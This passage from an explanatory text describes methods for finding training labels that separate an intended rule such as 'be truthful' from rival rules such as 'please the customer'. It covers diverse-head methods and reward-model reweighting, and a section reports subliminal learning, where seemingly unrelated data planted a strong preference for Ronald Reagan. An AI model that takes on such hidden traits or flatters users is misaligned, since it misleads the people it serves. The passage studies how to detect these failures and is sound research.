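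Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling either didn't help or did harm, probably because a conflict between bird and background can make a model unsure only if it represents both. Tamkin and colleagues found some support for this explanation. A linear classifier identified the combination of bird and background 40% of the time from a pretrained model's representations and 31% of the time from an untrained model's, compared with 25% for guessing. Even with pretraining, uncertainty sampling did no better than random sampling on tissue scans and satellite images, which look very different from the pretraining photographs.

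A more basic weakness is that the method's uncertainty estimates come from the same model that may have learned the rival rule. The model can be confident and wrong across a large region, and the method then never selects examples from that region to label. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a two-feature classifier.

The linear networks from the earlier theory show when this happens. On an input where two features disagreed, the network that gave the familiar feature 55% of the weight output 0.10, which is close enough to the boundary at zero that uncertainty sampling would choose the input. The network that gave it 98% output 0.96, almost the same as on an ordinary input, so uncertainty sampling would skip it. Uncertainty sampling can resolve a near-tie, but it may fail when the rival feature is very prominent.

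Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues propose choosing inputs to label based on their source, such as a camera or a hospital. Their method averages the model's uncertainty over all the unlabelled inputs from each source, then selects inputs to label from the source with the highest average. The model may be wrongly confident about a single image, but its average uncertainty tends to be higher for a source where the usual pattern fails. The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label, and on lymph-node scans from five hospitals.

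| How the method chose inputs | Labels for 70% accuracy on the worst group of digits | Labels for 90% accuracy at the worst hospital |
|---|---|---|
| From the most uncertain source | 106 | 66 |
| Equally from all sources | 360 | 464 |
| The most uncertain images | 736 | 370 |
| At random | not reached | not reached |

The digits were a favourable case because one of the four sources contained all the unusual examples and nothing else. Mixing the sources reduced the advantage. For the shop, a useful source might be the messages from the week of a courier strike, when the rules "sound confident" and "be truthful" would often give different answers.

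### Training predictors to disagree

Another approach is to learn several candidate rules and compare them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method called DivDis, which trains one network with several outputs, or *heads*. They illustrate it with labelled photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. Every head has to fit these labels, but on a second, unlabelled set of photographs the heads also have to differ. Training minimises

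errors on the labels + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × deviation from the expected share of each class

Mutual information measures how well one head's prediction can be inferred from another's. It is one bit if two heads always agree and the classes are equally common. It is also one bit if they always give opposite predictions, since each can still be inferred from the other and both heads could be using the same feature. It is zero if one head uses the animal, the other uses the background, and animal and background are unrelated in the unlabelled photographs. The last term prevents a head from predicting "cow" for every photograph.

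The method then ranks the unlabelled photographs by how strongly the heads disagree, which would put a cow in the desert near the top. People label the top few, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

Lee and colleagues also used the bird photographs, but with a matching background in every labelled example. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 36.0% for two independently trained classifiers with the same selection step. With four labels from the new data, it beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. Because training pushes the heads to make different predictions, this approach can find the intended rule even when an ordinary model would be confident in a more prominent one.

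How well DivDis works depends heavily on the unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that DivDis worked best when the two rules agreed on half of the unlabelled inputs, while D-BAT, a similar method, worked best when they disagreed on all of them. Away from these proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 points. Using the second-best combination of network design and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement. If none of the heads has learned the intended rule, the second-stage labels can only select the best of the wrong rules.

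The shop's rules might disagree on 1% of messages, so making the heads independent would force them to disagree on many ordinary questions too. ACE, a method from Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, needs only a lower limit on how often the rules disagree. With two heads, 10,000 unlabelled yes-or-no questions and a limit of 1%, it would work like this:

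1. Find the 50 questions on which the first head is most likely to answer "no" and the second "yes".
2. Find the 50 most likely to get the opposite pair of answers.
3. Train the heads to give those answers more confidently, then choose the questions again.

The remaining 9,900 questions do not push the heads to disagree. Confident answers also push each head's boundary towards regions with few inputs, so ACE relies on low-density separation and on the assumption that human concepts have their boundaries there.

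Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets. When the rules disagreed on 10% of inputs, ACE with a limit of 10% did best. With a limit of 50%, ACE did badly whenever the rules disagreed on fewer than half of the inputs, so developers need to know at least roughly how often the rules disagree. In an early test with language models, ACE was competitive at detecting tampered measurements without using the untrusted measurements.

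### Questions for language models and reward models

A language model can write out candidate interpretations of a request, then look for a question that would rule out about half of them. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), the model generates several solutions that fit the request so far and several questions it could ask. It then works out which solutions fit each possible answer and asks the question that splits them most evenly. With eight equally likely solutions, a question that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while a split of one and seven provides 0.54 bits. The method fails if the model misjudges which solutions fit an answer or never generates the intended solution.

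For reward models, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, developed HyRe. They trained 100 heads on the same preference data and added a different fixed random network to each head's output, to keep the heads from becoming identical. A few labelled comparisons from a new user or task then determine the weights:

weight of a head ∝ exp(−number of comparisons it gets wrong)

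A head that makes no mistakes in five comparisons gets about 20 times the weight of a head that makes three. This matches the earlier odds calculation for a learner that expects 27% of labels to be wrong, so one bad label can't eliminate a good head.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the original two-billion-parameter model scored 88.4% and a plain average of the heads scored 87.1%. Weighting the heads using five labels per dataset raised the score to 88.5%, and using ten raised it to 89.7%. The best possible weights, chosen with the test answers, gave 93.1%, so the heads could be combined into a better rule than ten labels were enough to find. HyRe didn't improve on the plain average in four other tests, where the inputs had changed more than people's preferences had. Lee and colleagues suspect that no combination of their heads fitted those tasks.

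Methods that reduce the number of labels may not choose labels that separate the candidate rules. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat standard preference datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Its two new selection methods favour pairs of replies with a large predicted gap in quality. Such pairs may teach a model a lot about good replies, but they may not separate the shop's three rules, which would all prefer a clear, accurate reply to gibberish. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a guarantee on the number of comparisons that depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case. It too concerns how efficiently a reward model learns from people's judgements, and it does not protect against mistakes in those judgements.

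Developers can also use disagreement between finished models to choose which cases to label. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports how twelve leading models responded to more than 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between two values. Violations of the developers' written specifications were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. Some of these scenarios exposed contradictions or vague wording in the specifications, which developers could clarify before collecting more labels. But this method would miss a rival rule that all twelve models had learned, because the models would agree with each other.

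### Forecasting what a dataset will teach

Developers could avoid some bad training runs if they knew what a model would learn from a dataset before training on it. *TuneAhead* (2026) predicts a fine-tuned model's score from measurements that take little compute, such as properties of the data and progress early in training. On the shop's files, though, a truthful model and one that tries to please the customer would get the same score.

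In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict unintended behaviour instead. Many of their cases involve *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that don't appear to mention it. For example, they fine-tuned a model on 8,747 examples that seemed unrelated to Ronald Reagan, and it then named him as its favourite leader almost every time. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in the data.

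Their forecast doesn't change the model's weights:

1. Run the training examples through the original model and record the activations at the last token of each.
2. Average these activations separately for each layer.
3. Ask the original model a test question, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and add the averages to its activations, multiplied by a strength α.
4. Sample several answers and count how often the unwanted behaviour appears.

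For Qwen3-14B, the forecasts for four such datasets were:

| Favourite named | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but greatly underestimates the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction.

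Forecasts of unsafe answers were no more reliable. The original model gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of test prompts. The forecast rates after training were 47.25% and 52.10% for two sets of harmless instructions, and roughly 45% for two sets of computer code. The actual rates were lower for the instructions (41.85% and 44.85%) than for the code (45.40% and 47.85%), so a developer who used the forecasts to choose the safer kind of data would have chosen wrongly.

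Even these results may make the method look better than it is. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and used the best result as the forecast, but a developer wouldn't know before training which strength to use. With four of the Reagan examples, the forecast was 17.6% at a strength of 2 and zero at a strength of 3, because large additions make the model produce nonsense. The biased datasets also contained no ordinary examples, and including some would probably make the signal harder to find.

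The method takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, and the shop could try it on its five replies. If the altered model started producing replies that offered a three-year warranty, the owners could add a label for the warranty question or use inoculation prompting against "please the customer". They would have to think of the warranty question first, because the forecast covers only the behaviour that someone tests.

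### Which failures better questions can fix

| Failure | What helps |
|---|---|
| The intended rule is absent or distorted | None of the questioning methods; more pretraining or many more labels may |
| Both rules fit every label | Uncertainty sampling, disagreeing heads, questions that split generated solutions |
| A rival is more prominent | Disagreeing heads, sampling by source, and uncertainty sampling if the rival's lead is small |
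| The labels have systematic errors | Correcting the labels or getting them from a better source |

Forecasting doesn't fix any of these failures, but it may reveal the resulting behaviour early enough to change the data.

A question can only select among rules the model can learn from the labels. If the model has no good concept of truthfulness, even the best question about parcels will select only the best available substitute. Fine-tuning with the representation held nearly fixed may help reveal this problem, as the city-map experiments did.

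Systematic errors are a greater danger, because well-chosen questions can make them worse. In the headphones example, it took about 350 replies to put "say what the staff believe" ahead of "be truthful", because only seven of them contained the mistake. An active learner would ask the staff only about headphones, where the two rules disagree, so seven answers would be enough to produce the same result.

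The same thing happens with any rival rule of the form "say what the labellers believe". It differs from "be truthful" only where the labellers are mistaken, so the labellers will give the wrong label on every example that separates the two rules. Asking more staff doesn't help if those staff share the mistake, but the shop can check its written returns policy. For questions that nobody can check, developers may have no correct label that separates the rules.

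Methods for training agents also depend on correct labels. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) doesn't require developers to know the rival goal, or which game levels distinguish it from the intended one. But it assumes that the agent can train on those levels once they have been identified, and that the reward there is correct. The paper acknowledges that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases.

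Developers can sometimes find systematic errors by examining the labels they already have. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) uses sparse autoencoders to find the features that predict which of two replies people prefer. The method distinguishes the preferences a dataset could reveal from those its labellers actually express. For example, if every pair contains two equally confident replies, the labels can't show whether people prefer confidence.

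Movva et al. found that users of LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic replies. The rule "never refuse" would fit such votes better than the rule most developers intend. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance. Their method found the pattern without anyone suggesting it in advance, but people still had to decide that it was a mistake.
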